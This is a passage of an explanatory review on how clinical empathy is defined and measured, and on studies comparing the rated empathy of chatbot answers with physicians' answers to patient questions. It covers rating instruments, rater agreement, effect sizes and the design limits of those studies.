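# Measuring the Empathy and Bedside Manner of AI Systems from Text, and What Text Shows of the Clinical Relationship

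## Clinical empathy and the instruments that measure it

Clinical empathy is a clinician's ability to understand a patient's situation and feelings, convey that understanding, and act on it in a way that helps. Medical schools teach it and examiners test it, partly because studies associate it with less pain and anxiety and higher patient satisfaction. Since 2023, researchers have also been scoring it in the output of chatbots built on large language models, which are AI systems that learn to write from vast amounts of text. Usually a rater scores a chatbot's answer and a clinician's answer to the same patient question for empathy, and the chatbot usually scores higher. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) found 15 comparisons available by November 2024, and the AI had significantly higher ratings in 13 of them.

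The value of an empathy rating depends on what the rater took "empathy" to mean, and empathy researchers disagree on the definition.

### What the word covers

*Patient and Practitioner Perspectives on the Definition and Measurement of Therapeutic Empathy* (Bennett-Weston and Howick, 2025) starts from a review of 39 definitions, which share six components: exploring the patient's perspective, understanding it, reaching a shared understanding with the patient, feeling something in response, taking therapeutic action, and keeping personal and professional boundaries throughout. Most authors sort these into a cognitive part (grasping how things look and feel to the other person), an emotional or "affective" part (being moved by it) and a behavioural part (what the other person can see or hear of it). The literature that *Medical students' understanding of clinical empathy* draws on also includes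 a moral part.

Researchers disagree mostly about the role of emotion in clinical empathy. Hojat, whose questionnaire is widely used in medical education, gives it little place. *The Jefferson Scale of Empathy* presents Hojat's definition of empathy in patient care as a predominantly cognitive attribute that involves understanding the patient's suffering rather than feeling it, combined with a capacity to communicate that understanding and an intention to help. Hojat calls a mainly emotional reaction sympathy and holds that the two have different consequences for patients. *Digital clinical empathy in a live chat* applies much the same definition to a text service and treats empathy as a skill that people can learn, not a personality trait.

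Halpern (2003), in *What is clinical empathy?*, objected that medical educators had redefined empathy as detached cognition, although outside medicine it involves emotional resonance. Halpern argued that removing the emotion also damages the doctor's understanding, because a doctor who is emotionally attuned to a patient learns more about what the patient feels.

The choice of definition matters a good deal for a machine, because a system with no feelings could meet much of Hojat's definition but would lack what Halpern cares about. *Large Language Models and Empathy* (Sorin, Brin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies from 2023 and credited the models with elements of cognitive empathy, such as recognising emotions and replying supportively. Rating studies mostly avoid this dispute because they measure perceived empathy, meaning how empathetic a rater judges a reply or a clinician to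 be, whatever the author feels.

Bedside manner is the way a clinician behaves towards a patient, including courtesy, warmth, attention and clarity. A doctor may be polite or brusque whether or not they understand what is frightening the patient. Compassion is a response to suffering that includes the wish to relieve it. Sinclair, Beamer and colleagues (2017), in *Sympathy, empathy, and compassion*, interviewed people with advanced cancer about all three because these terms are often confused in the healthcare literature.

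The clinical relationship is broader than any of these: it is a continuing bond between a patient and a clinician, with trust, shared goals, a memory of past care, and someone who is responsible. *Could Empathy Be Taught?* describes the bond as more than an exchange of information, because the patient and clinician make decisions, set goals and plan treatment together. Empathy may help build this bond, but a doctor can show empathy to a stranger in a single visit, while the bond takes longer to form.

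### Lay and medical definitions

Patients and doctors may also mean different things by "empathy". For *What is clinical empathy?* (2021), which shares its title with Halpern's article, the psychologist Judith Hall and colleagues surveyed 150 undergraduates, 152 members of the public, 95 physicians and 89 cancer patients. They asked each person to rate how well 49 possible physician behaviours fitted their own definition of physician empathy. The behaviours fell into three clusters. Relationship-oriented behaviours had the strongest support, followed by emotionally involved ones, and then conscientious and reassuring ones. Physicians put notably more weight on emotional involvement than patients did.

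Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, summarize this work as showing that laypeople lean towards the overall quality of the relationship, while physicians lean towards their own emotional experience. The 2021 data fit the claim about physicians well, but the claim about laypeople needs qualifying, because both physicians and cancer patients in that study endorsed the relationship items more than students and the public did. The firmer finding is that doctors are more likely than patients to count a doctor's own feelings as part of empathy.

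Bennett-Weston and Howick found no such gap. They interviewed eight patients and eight practitioners, and both groups described empathy as something the practitioner shows: interest in the person, active listening, understanding, emotional engagement, and a response to the person's needs. In focus groups with 69 people in Singapore, doctors, nurses, allied health workers and students also described empathy consistently (*Defining clinical empathy*, 2021), but this agreement among professions is little evidence of how patients see it. These results are probably compatible with that gap. Interviews are good at bringing out what people share, and ratings of 49 items can detect a difference in emphasis that nobody would mention in conversation.

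Elsewhere, Hall goes further and argues that "empathy" is too vague a word for research and that people should name the specific behaviours, emotions or skills they mean. Few researchers who compare chatbots with doctors have done this.

### Asking the clinician, the patient or an onlooker

The simplest way to measure empathy is to ask clinicians about their own. *Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments* (Bernardo, Cecílio-Fernandes and colleagues, 2018) describes the Jefferson Scale of Empathy as 20 statements that clinicians rate from 1 to 7 by how much they agree, for a total between 20 and 140. Critics say the scale omits emotion or therapeutic action. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which psychologists developed for the general population, has 28 items on a five-point scale and puts more emphasis on emotion. *Impact of physician empathy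 on patient outcomes* includes a sample item on empathic concern: "I am often quite touched by things that I see happen." None of the 15 comparisons with chatbots relied on self-report.

Patients can instead rate the doctor, as in the CARE measure (Consultation and Relational Empathy). After a consultation, the patient scores ten items from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), for a total of 10 to 50. As worded in *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews*, the first six items cover whether the doctor listened, put the patient at ease, let the patient tell their story, took an interest in the whole person, understood the patient's concerns, and showed care and compassion. The last four cover whether the doctor stayed positive and explained things clearly, and whether the patient came away with more control and a jointly made plan. *Assessment of empathy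 by simulated patients* reports that the developers regard the first six as mainly emotional and the last four as cognitive and behavioural. *Assessing the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) Measure* (Bikker, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2017) describes the questionnaire as widely validated in primary and secondary care, where respondents had just seen a practitioner about their own health.

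The patient version of the Jefferson Scale is shorter, with five items scored from 1 to 7 and a total of 5 to 35. The Working Alliance Inventory, from psychotherapy, comes closest to measuring the relationship itself. Its items cover the bond between client and therapist and how far they agree on the goals and tasks of treatment, so nobody can fill it in sensibly without having dealt with the therapist.

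Three more sets of criteria came into AI research with AMIE, a conversational diagnostic system from Google. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) borrowed criteria from ordinary medical practice to score typed consultations with patient actors, who are trained to play a patient from a script and then rate the consultation. One set, the GMCPQ, is a UK General Medical Council questionnaire that doctors use to collect pat
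 feedback when they renew their licence. The preprint, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), lists all its items: politeness, putting the patient at ease, listening, assessing the condition, explaining, confidentiality, honesty, and whether the patient would be happy to come back. None of the items mentions empathy by name. A GMCPQ score is best read as a measure of bedside manner and trust, with some clinical skill mixed in.

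PACES comes from a Royal College of Physicians examination. Its empathy question is "How empathic was the doctor?", rated from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). PCCBP, which derives from a review of best practice in patient-centred communication, has six headings, among them fostering the relationship and responding to emotions, and specialist physicians rate each from very poor to excellent. The patient actors also answered the PACES empathy question and completed a yes-or-no checklist on the relationship heading, so the ratings don't divide neatly between observers and patients. Tu and colleagues call the whole package a pilot rubric. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a later trial of AMIE in a real clinic, kept the PACES question but replaced "doctor" with "AI".

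Observers can also code a conversation piece by piece instead of rating their overall impression. In *Measuring empathy in OSCEs*, Hepner, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) did this with medical students in an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), where candidates see patient actors. They used the Verona coding system to mark each point where the "patient" voiced or hinted at a worry, then classified the student's response, for instance by whether it acknowledged the emotion. The Empathic Communication Coding System grades each such response from 0 (denial) to 6 (shared experience). *Is Sociodemographic Status Associated with Empathic Communication and Decision Quality* applied it to transcripts of diabetes visits. Both systems need an exchange between patient and clinician, so Ruben and colleagues drew up their own list for single written replies. Its 13 elements include validation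 of emotion, reassurance, collaborative language and an impression of hurry. Trained assistants rated each element on a three-point scale from not present to very present.

### How far the ratings agree

Instruments that measure clinical empathy agree poorly with one another, and self-report agrees least with the rest. Bernardo and colleagues compared the self-ratings of 51 Brazilian physicians with ratings from 945 of their patients. The correlation between the physicians' Jefferson self-ratings and their patients' CARE scores was 0.01, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. With the patient version of the Jefferson Scale it was 0.23, which is not distinguishable from chance in a sample of 51 doctors. *Patient perceptions of physician empathy, satisfaction with physician, interpersonal trust, and compliance* split 29 physicians into thirds by their self-ratings, and their patients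 gave the three groups average scores of 30.1, 30.0 and 28.8 out of 35. *Investigating the relation between self-assessment and patients' assessments of physicians-in-training empathy* covered 86 trainees and 566 patients, and again found no relation between the two groups' total scores.

A doctor's opinion of their own empathy is a poor guide to what patients experienced, although the evidence is not unanimous. *Interventions to cultivate physician empathy* cites work in which the two Jefferson scales correlated significantly, more so with real patients than with actors.

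Two questionnaires completed by the same patients agree more closely but are still not interchangeable. In the Brazilian study, CARE and the patient version of the Jefferson Scale correlated at 0.56, so they share about a third of their variance. The average CARE score was 43.5 at the private clinic and 38.2 at the public clinic. The doctors may have differed in empathy, or the surroundings may have influenced the patients' ratings.

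Patients and trained observers also disagree, mainly about consultations that the observers rate poorly. Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016), in *Rating Communication in GP Consultations*, filmed consultations in English general practices, had patients rate the doctor's communication straight afterwards, and then had four physicians who teach communication score 56 of the films. The correlation between patients' and physicians' scores was 0.29. Where the physicians saw good communication, patients usually did too. But of the 19 patients whose consultations were in the physicians' lowest-scoring third, 8 gave 75 or more out of 100, and the most common patient score overall was 100. Burt and colleagues suspect that some patients hold back from criticising their doctor. They also argue that the two groups judge related but distinct things, with observers assessing whether the doctor followed good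 practice and patients reporting what the consultation was like for them.

Ratings by patient actors fall somewhere in between. Among 56 students in Geneva, Hepner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between the overall empathy scores given by the actor and by an observer watching the recording. The students' own scores did not correlate significantly with either (0.16 and 0.18). In *Can we rely on simulated patients' satisfaction with their consultation*, actors and professional observers disagreed in 26% of 62 consultations.

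### The single question

Most comparisons of chatbots with clinicians use none of these instruments. Howcroft and colleagues found that 14 of 15 relied on unvalidated measures, and that the judges were generally proxy raters, people who rate a reply meant for someone else. Raters usually answer a single question, a pattern set by Ayers and colleagues' 2023 study of answers on a Reddit medical forum. Ruben and colleagues reused that study's wording, in which raters score "the empathy or bedside manner provided" from 1 to 5.

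Because of the "or" in that phrase, a rater who finds a reply courteous but uncomprehending has no way to record it. The wordings that Howcroft and colleagues collected from other studies are even looser. In one study, raters judged how "empathetic or friendly" a response was. In another, they scored its compassion on a scale from very unsympathetic to very sympathetic, which mixes compassion with sympathy, though both Hojat and Sinclair would want to keep those two separate from empathy. In a third, raters scored how well the answer conveyed understanding and care, from 0 to 10. Any average across these studies treats friendliness, sympathy, compassion and understanding as a single quantity.

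There is still a reasonable case for using a single question. In Geneva the actors' one overall score correlated at 0.88 with their answers on the five-item Jefferson patient scale, and the observer's at 0.89, so the longer form added little. The patients and practitioners whom Bennett-Weston and Howick interviewed also wanted short, simple scales. But each of those correlations comes from one person scoring the same encounter twice, and a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating, would produce equally high correlations. The Geneva raters also had a filmed conversation of up to 18 minutes to judge, whereas a proxy rater may have only a paragraph.

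A validated questionnaire does not solve the problem by itself either. The one study in the review that used CARE had proxies apply it to written text, which gives them little basis for scoring items about being allowed to tell your story or making a plan together.

### Reliability, construct validity and the size of a difference

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when repeated. For questionnaires, researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when scores on the items rise and fall together. Bernardo and colleagues obtained 0.97 for CARE and 0.88 for the patient version of the Jefferson Scale. A single question has no alpha, so researchers have to check its reliability by comparing raters.

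Burt and colleagues show how that works. The variance in their physicians' scores was 1.01 between consultations, which is the real signal, and 1.18 between physicians judging the same consultation, which is noise. Averaging four raters cuts the noise to a quarter:

reliability = 1.01 / (1.01 + 1.18/4) ≈ 0.77

With one rater, the same formula gives 1.01 / (1.01 + 1.18) ≈ 0.46, so more than half the variation in a single expert's scores would be noise. Noise also lowers correlations, but correcting for it raises the correlation of 0.29 only to 0.33, so noise does not explain why patients and physicians disagreed.

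Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the thing it is named after. Reliability does not guarantee it, since raters could agree perfectly on a score that measured politeness instead. The standard test requires a score to correlate with other measures of the same thing and not to correlate closely with measures of different things. The correlation of 0.56 between CARE and the Jefferson patient scale is a middling result on the first. On the second requirement, participants in the experiment by Ruben and colleagues also rated each reply for quality, trust, liking and overall goodness, and all four followed the same pattern as empathy. Perhaps the replies that were better in one respect were better in every respect, but a halo effect would produce the same pattern.

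The validity of a questionnaire depends partly on how it is used. *Professionalism and Empathy Assessment in Undergraduate Medical Students* treats patient-rated scores as evidence of perceived empathy in one encounter, which can vary with the case and the patient's expectations, rather than of a stable trait. A questionnaire validated on clinic visits is not automatically valid when a stranger uses it to rate a forum post.

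Because studies use scales of 1 to 5, 0 to 10 and 10 to 50, reviewers convert each result to a standardized mean difference, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 conventionally count as small, medium and large. The result can depend heavily on which standard deviation is used. Ruben and colleagues report average empathy ratings of 3.25 for chatbot replies and 2.60 for physicians' replies, with standard deviations of 0.80 and 0.76. Dividing the gap of 0.65 by the average standard deviation, about 0.78, gives 0.83, a large effect. Their published figure is 0.56, a medium effect, which matches dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences.

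For the 13 studies that Howcroft and colleagues could pool, the standardized mean difference was 0.87 in favour of the AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. They translate this as roughly two points on a ten-point scale. It can also be turned into a probability. Suppose that ratings of AI replies and of human replies each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the AI curve sits 0.87 higher. Draw one rating at random from each and subtract the human one from the AI one. The result has an average of 0.87 and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, hence a standard deviation of √2. The AI reply wins whenever the result is above zero, and with Φ for the normal distribution function the chance of that is

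Φ(0.87/√2) = Φ(0.615) ≈ 0.73

A random AI reply therefore scores higher than a random human reply about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to about 65% and 80%. These figures assume that ratings follow bell curves, which is only an approximation because ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5 and often tie. The 73% also applies to replies drawn independently of each other. For two answers to the same patient's question, the figure could be higher or lower, depending on whether chatbots and doctors tend to score well on the same questions.

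## Blind ratings of single written answers

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, asked whether ChatGPT could draft replies to the electronic messages that patients send their doctors. Later studies have mostly followed their method. The team could not use real patient messages because ChatGPT did not comply with the US law on the privacy of health records, so they used r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members where anyone can post a medical question and volunteers answer. Moderators verify the credentials of those who say they are health professionals.

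The researchers drew 195 questions at random from the posts of October 2022, each with its first reply from a verified physician. In December they pasted the full text of each question into a fresh ChatGPT session, running GPT-3.5, so that no earlier question could affect the answer. They deleted text that revealed the source, such as a statement that the writer was an AI, and labelled the two replies "response 1" and "response 2" in random order. Three clinicians from a team of five then read the question and both replies, chose the better one, and scored each from 1 to 5 for the quality of its information and for empathy or bedside manner. The three clinicians' scores on each measure were averaged to give the reply's final score.

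The clinicians preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 judgements. They also gave it higher average scores for quality (4.13 against 3.26) and empathy (3.65 against 2.15). Later reviews often quote the share of replies that averaged 4 ("empathetic") or more, which was 45.1% for the chatbot (88 replies) and 4.6% for the physicians (9 replies), a ratio of 9.8. More than half of the chatbot's replies therefore also fell below that cut-off. The ratio depends heavily on the cut-off used. If a reply only has to reach 3 ("moderately empathetic"), the shares become 85.1% and 19.5%, and the ratio drops to 4.4.

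The example answers suggest what the clinicians were responding to. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician wrote that it sounded as if they would be fine, told them to flush the eye and gave the number for poison control. This answer scored 2.33 for empathy. ChatGPT's answer, which scored 4.67, said it was sorry to hear what had happened, explained how to rinse the eye, and only at the end said that blindness was unlikely. ChatGPT did not always score well. It gave someone with pain, swelling and a little blood near the tailbone a list of possible causes that included cancer, and the clinicians rated this answer 2.00, not far above the 1.33 for the physician's two sentences.

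In a third case, a head injury, the physician's list of warning signs scored higher for quality than ChatGPT's reply (4.67 against 4.33), yet all three clinicians preferred ChatGPT's. Its tone may have been the reason, since its empathy score was twice as high. But the raters did distinguish quality from empathy to some extent. The two scores correlated at 0.59 across the physicians' replies and at only 0.32 across the chatbot's, which is lower than a strong halo effect would produce.

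Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians who rated the answers were also coauthors of the paper, that nobody had validated the scales, and that the chatbot's replies were about four times as long as the physicians'. Blinding may also have been imperfect, because a rater who had used ChatGPT could probably recognise its style. But the coauthors' hopes are unlikely to explain the whole result. In an experiment on author labels, Ruben and colleagues gave answers from the same study to other readers, and the chatbot still led, though by 0.65 points instead of 1.50.

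These clinicians were proxies for patients, as were the raters in all 15 comparisons that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed. Sorin and colleagues write in their review that patients preferred the chatbot's responses in 78.6% of cases, but clinicians on the research team made those choices.

### How far the studies disagree

Howcroft and colleagues' pooled difference of 0.87 averages studies with very different results, ranging from 0.99 in favour of the doctors to 2.08 in favour of the AI. An estimated 97% of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance (I² = 97%). The confidence interval describes how precisely we know the average across studies, and with this much real variation it is a poor guide to what a new study in a new clinic would find.

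Howcroft and colleagues give enough detail to estimate that second range for the nine GPT-4 studies. Their average is 1.03, with a standard error of about 0.16, and the variance of the true effects between studies is 0.19. With nine studies, the multiplier for a 95% range is about 2.36, so a new GPT-4 study should land within

1.03 ± 2.36 × √(0.19 + 0.16²) ≈ 1.03 ± 1.10

or roughly from −0.07 to 2.13. In other words, a well-run new comparison could find almost no difference or an enormous one, and neither would contradict the existing evidence.

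The four GPT-3.5 studies average 0.51, with an interval from −0.14 to 1.16, so this subgroup shows no significant advantage for the AI. One study with a strongly negative result accounts for much of the low average. These results don't establish that GPT-4 was more empathetic than GPT-3.5, because the difference between the two subgroups is not significant (P = .16) and the models answered different questions and were compared with different clinicians.

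Two studies favoured doctors, and both concern dermatology. Reynolds and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with dermatologists, who came out ahead by 0.99. The preference was clear among physician raters but not significant among the others. Li and colleagues had coders count expressions of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in live chats instead of using ratings. Dermatologists used more of these expressions overall, but Med-PaLM 2, a medical model that had not been prompted to sound empathetic, used more expressions of compassion. Dermatology may have little to do with either result, since both studies also differed from the others in design.

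In a more recent review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) searched up to March 2025, included ten studies and pooled four of them, which gave a difference of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60) in favour of the AI. This is not independent confirmation, because the earlier review had already included six of the ten studies, including at least three of the four they pooled.

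It is also unclear which four studies those were. Richter and colleagues include the Reddit study in their methods, but their results section replaces it with a study of bowel disease by Yan and colleagues. As a rough check, the effect sizes in the earlier review give a simple average of about 1.08 with the Reddit study, or about 0.60 with the bowel disease study, which found practically no difference. The published 1.02 is much closer to the first figure, though a weighted average need not match a simple one. Whichever study was included, the second review adds little evidence to the first.

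### The study that used the CARE measure

The Reddit study has one of the largest effects in the pool, 1.91. The smallest effect favouring the AI, 0.15, comes from the only study that used a validated questionnaire, *ChatGPT vs. neurologists* (Maida, Moccia and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 1,133 Italians with multiple sclerosis scored written answers on the CARE measure without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT's answers scored 1.38 points higher than the neurologists' answers.

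Part of the contrast comes from how the standard deviations were calculated. Ayers and colleagues' 1.91 is the gap of 1.50 points divided by about 0.79, the standard deviation of scores already averaged over three raters, which removes much of the noise. Maida and colleagues' 0.15 is 1.38 points divided by about 9.1, the standard deviation of individual patients' scores, which includes all the disagreement between patients. If half the variance of a single rating in the Reddit study was disagreement between raters, undoing the averaging would reduce 1.91 to about 1.56. The contrast would still be large. It is also large when each gap is compared with the range of its scale, since 1.50 points is 38% of the range of a scale from 1 to 5, and 1.38 points is about 3% of CARE's 40-point range.

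We can't tell whether the better questionnaire made the advantage disappear, because this study also differed from the Reddit study in nearly every other way. Five neurologists drew up 14 common questions from their patients' emails, and 19 others chose the four most relevant. Another five wrote the human answers together in online meetings, discussing each until they agreed. A final group of five checked ChatGPT's answers for errors and found none. ChatGPT was therefore compared with answers that five specialists had polished together, whereas the human answers in the Reddit study were quick replies from individual volunteers.

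Four questions are also very few, and the results varied a good deal between them:

| Question | CARE, ChatGPT | CARE, neurologists | Patients who preferred ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tired in summer: what to do? | 34.24 | 28.91 | 69% |
| A new lesion on a brain scan: what to do? | 31.25 | 30.89 | 59% |
| Tiring sooner on long walks: a relapse? | 32.38 | 31.58 | 39% |
| Is an antibiotic for a urinary infection safe for me? | 29.54 | 30.87 | 38% |

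Nearly all of ChatGPT's lead comes from the question about summer tiredness. The average gap over the other three questions is −0.06, which is close to zero. Having more than a thousand patients makes the estimate precise for these four pairs of answers, but provides little evidence about a fifth pair. The study might well have reported a tie if it had used a different question instead of the one about summer tiredness.

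In the third row, ChatGPT scored slightly higher on CARE, but most patients preferred the neurologists' answer and were more satisfied with it. Someone who asks whether they are having a relapse presumably wants a clear answer first, and a kinder tone may not make up for a less useful answer. Across all four questions, satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two sources.

### Who the human writers were

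Each of these gaps depends on both the chatbot and the humans it is compared with, but studies have paid far more attention to the chatbot. The "human clinicians" in Howcroft and colleagues' review include volunteers on Reddit, surgeons, psychotherapists, reception nurses in an outpatient trial, and patient relations officers who reply to complaints. The comparison with patient relations officers, who may not be clinicians, produced the largest gap in the pool, 2.08.

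Scores from four studies that used scales of 1 to 5 show the problem. Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024), in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, took 100 questions that the public had asked a panel of specialists on a German website. They had 64 patients from a hospital and its partner practices rate the panel's answers and GPT-4's, and then had physicians do the same. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, compared ChatGPT's answers with physicians' answers to questions about autism on a Chinese website. Yan and colleagues, in the bowel disease study that Richter and colleagues describe, compared ChatGPT with gastroenterologists.

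| Study | Human writers | Raters | Chatbot | Humans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | Volunteer physicians on Reddit | Clinicians | 3.65 | 2.15 | 1.50 |
| Armbruster and colleagues | Specialists on a German website | Patients | 4.18 | 2.70 | 1.48 |
| Armbruster and colleagues | The same | Physicians | 4.49 | 3.07 | 1.42 |
| He, Zhang and colleagues | Physicians on a Chinese website | Clinicians | 3.64 | 3.13 | 0.51 |
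| Yan and colleagues | Gastroenterologists | Several evaluators | 3.98 | 3.95 | 0.03 |

ChatGPT's average is almost the same in the autism study as in the Reddit study, but the gap between ChatGPT and the physicians is a third of the size because the physicians scored about a point higher. Across the table, the human averages span 1.80 points and the chatbot's span 0.85. The studies used different raters, languages, versions of ChatGPT and scale labels, so their scores are only roughly comparable. Still, the table suggests that the size of "the AI advantage" depends at least as much on which doctors a study used as on the chatbot.

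The autism study also shows that Ayers and colleagues' 4.6% can be misleading as a statement about doctors. In the autism study, 43.5% of the physicians' scores were 4 or more, against 62.3% of ChatGPT's. These percentages count single ratings, while Ayers and colleagues' count averages of three, which reach 4 less often, so the true difference between 4.6% and 43.5% is smaller than it looks. A local chatbot, ERNIE Bot, did no better than the physicians. Although ChatGPT scored higher than the physicians on empathy, Richter and colleagues report that evaluators chose the physicians' answers 46.9% of the time and ChatGPT's 34.9%.

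Reddit volunteers are unpaid, write to strangers, and have no records to consult. Their replies are real medical advice, but they are a poor sample of how doctors write to their own patients. Only two of the 15 studies had clinicians answering their own patients with access to the record. These were Reynolds and colleagues' dermatology study (−0.99) and Small and colleagues' study of portal messages (0.48), and both fall below the pooled average. Two studies can't establish a pattern, especially as Small and colleagues did not use an empathy scale. Their reviewers first decided whether a reply was usable and could then tick empathy as one of the reasons.

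Even that design leaves out the patient's history with the doctor. A two-line message may look curt to an outside rater but friendly to someone who has seen the same doctor for ten years. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they studied questions in isolation, whereas a doctor may build on an existing relationship.

The forum comparison still has some value, because many people do put medical questions to strangers online, and for them a volunteer's reply is the realistic alternative to ChatGPT. Busy doctors may also answer their own patients as tersely as these volunteers do. But the result only supports a claim about replies on Reddit. The broader claim that AI is more empathetic than doctors needs evidence about doctors who knew the patient, had the time, and were making an effort.

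### Doctors who set out to be empathetic, and newer models

A study from a Japanese intensive care department comes closer to the last of those conditions. Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026), in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, wrote three scenarios about patients close to death, with 15 questions from patients or relatives. Intensive care specialists with more than ten years' experience, who were instructed to be clear and empathetic, answered the questions. GPT-5 answered the same questions from a prompt that also asked for empathy. A separate group of specialists revised drafts from GPT-5. Fifteen doctors, 15 nurses and 15 people from outside healthcare then rated all 45 texts blind, from 1 to 5.

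The professionals gave the physicians' and GPT-5's answers the same median empathy score, 3.2, and gave the revised drafts 4.3. The lay raters' medians were 3.0 for the physicians, 3.3 for GPT-5 and 4.1 for the revised drafts. The difference between the physicians and GPT-5 among lay raters was not significant in the main analysis, but in a second analysis, which used every individual rating, GPT-5 scored slightly higher, by 0.22 points. The revised drafts also scored highest on medical validity, while GPT-5 alone scored slightly lower than the physicians or no differently, depending on the analysis.

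GPT-5, a much stronger model than GPT-3.5, did not clearly beat experienced doctors who knew that empathy was part of the task. This fits the idea that the large gaps in earlier studies came partly from doctors who were not trying to write warmly. It doesn't prove it, because the language, clinical setting and answer length also changed, and GPT-5's answers were the shortest in this study. The study is also small, and its questions came from researchers instead of patients.

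The success of the revised drafts is hard to interpret because, as Kokita and colleagues point out, only these answers went through two stages of writing. A doctor who revised another doctor's draft might have done equally well, but nobody tested that. The revisers were also different people from the doctors who wrote alone, so they may have been better writers. Raters saw all three answers to a question together, which can exaggerate differences. They also agreed poorly with one another. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was about 0.28 for empathy, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

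In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, 36 health workers in Lagos answered patients' questions in 2024 with and without a GPT model. Clinicians' empathy scores varied widely in both conditions and were only slightly higher with the model's help. This study and the previous one differ in who wrote the answers, in the model and in the patients' situation, so it is hard to say why the earlier gain was large and this one small.

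Other recent work uses newer models but doesn't include answers written by doctors. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, physicians and patients rated answers from systems that included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.0 Sonnet, with Google Search as the baseline. Both groups most often ranked Gemini first and Google Search last, but a search engine is a low bar for empathy. Agreement among the physicians was also very weak, at 0.109 for one rater and 0.379 for the average of five. Even when five physicians' scores were averaged, well under half the variation reflected differences between answers that the physicians agreed on.

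*AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer*, a September 2026 summary from the Center to Advance Palliative Care (CAPC), reports that people living with cancer preferred empathic statements written by an AI to those written by palliative care physicians. This is a tougher comparison than the one on Reddit, because these physicians specialize in difficult conversations and the judges had the illness concerned. CAPC names positive language as a possible reason. If that is right, the patients may have been choosing the more hopeful statement, which may not have been the one that showed a better understanding of their situation.

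The data may come from a trial with a very similar design, Mayo Clinic's *Patient Preferences In Empathetic Communication By AI Vs Human Authorship*. In that trial, patients read two short statements about their cancer, one by an AI and one by a palliative care physician, written independently but with the same instructions. According to the registry entry that Syfrah (2025) reproduces, half the surveys named the author of each statement, so only the other half were a blind test. Using identical instructions improves on the forum studies, but a short statement written for a researcher is even further from a consultation than a reply to a question is, because the patient had not said anything for the writer to understand.

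### Can a lack of empathy in AI text do harm?

Howcroft and colleagues conclude from their results that AI in text is "unlikely to cause harm through deficits in empathy". This claim has decent support as far as tone is concerned. Harm would presumably come from the coldest replies rather than the average one, and ChatGPT did better there too. In the Reddit study, far fewer of ChatGPT's replies than of the physicians' scored below "moderately empathetic".

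As a claim about harm, this goes further than the evidence. None of the ratings came from the person who needed the answer, so the studies could not show whether anyone felt dismissed, gave up on treatment or failed to seek help. Howcroft and colleagues call the clinical relevance of the differences uncertain, and they judged six of the 15 studies to be at serious risk of bias. Evidence that AI answers are no colder than those of Reddit volunteers also offers little assurance to a patient who would otherwise have heard from their own doctor.

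A kindly worded answer can still give unhelpful advice. Armbruster and colleagues asked three physicians in the relevant specialty to flag potentially harmful advice, and 16 of GPT-4's 100 answers drew a flag from at least one of them. Most of the objections concerned too much or too little treatment or diagnosis, or poor explanation. The physicians scored the flagged answers lower than the rest for usefulness (3.93 against 4.59) and correctness (3.84 against 4.62), but the patients rated them just as empathetic and useful as the other answers.

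Patients could hardly have caught some of the errors. Spotting one required knowing that gallstones larger than three centimetres carry a higher risk of cancer. Physicians judged the answers from the website's panel of human experts potentially harmful in 16.6% of their ratings, compared with about 5% for GPT-4's answers. These results show that patients can give high marks for empathy to an answer that a specialist would not want them to follow, but sixteen answers are too few to show that a warm tone makes people trust bad advice.

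## How length, wording and choice of rater change the score

Chatbots tend to write longer replies than doctors do, and readers may take length as a sign of care. Harvard Health's *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?* raises this objection and adds that length can reveal to supposedly blinded raters whether a chatbot or a doctor wrote the reply. In *Empathy AI in healthcare*, longer responses also tended to receive higher compassion ratings. If length fully explained the chatbots' lead, it would disappear when chatbots and doctors wrote replies of equal length.

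### Replies of similar length

One way to test the effect of length is to ask the same chatbot for a full answer and a brief one. Soroudi, Gozali and colleagues (2024) did this in *Comparing Provider and ChatGPT Responses to Breast Reconstruction Patient Questions*, using ten questions from patients' electronic messages. Two versions of ChatGPT answered each question at both lengths, and plastic surgeons and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners) wrote their own answers. Medical students scored every answer for empathy from 1 to 5. The chatbots' answers averaged 2.9 and the clinicians' 2.0. According to Howcroft and colleagues, the brief chatbot answers alone did not score significantly higher than the clinicians' (P = .125).

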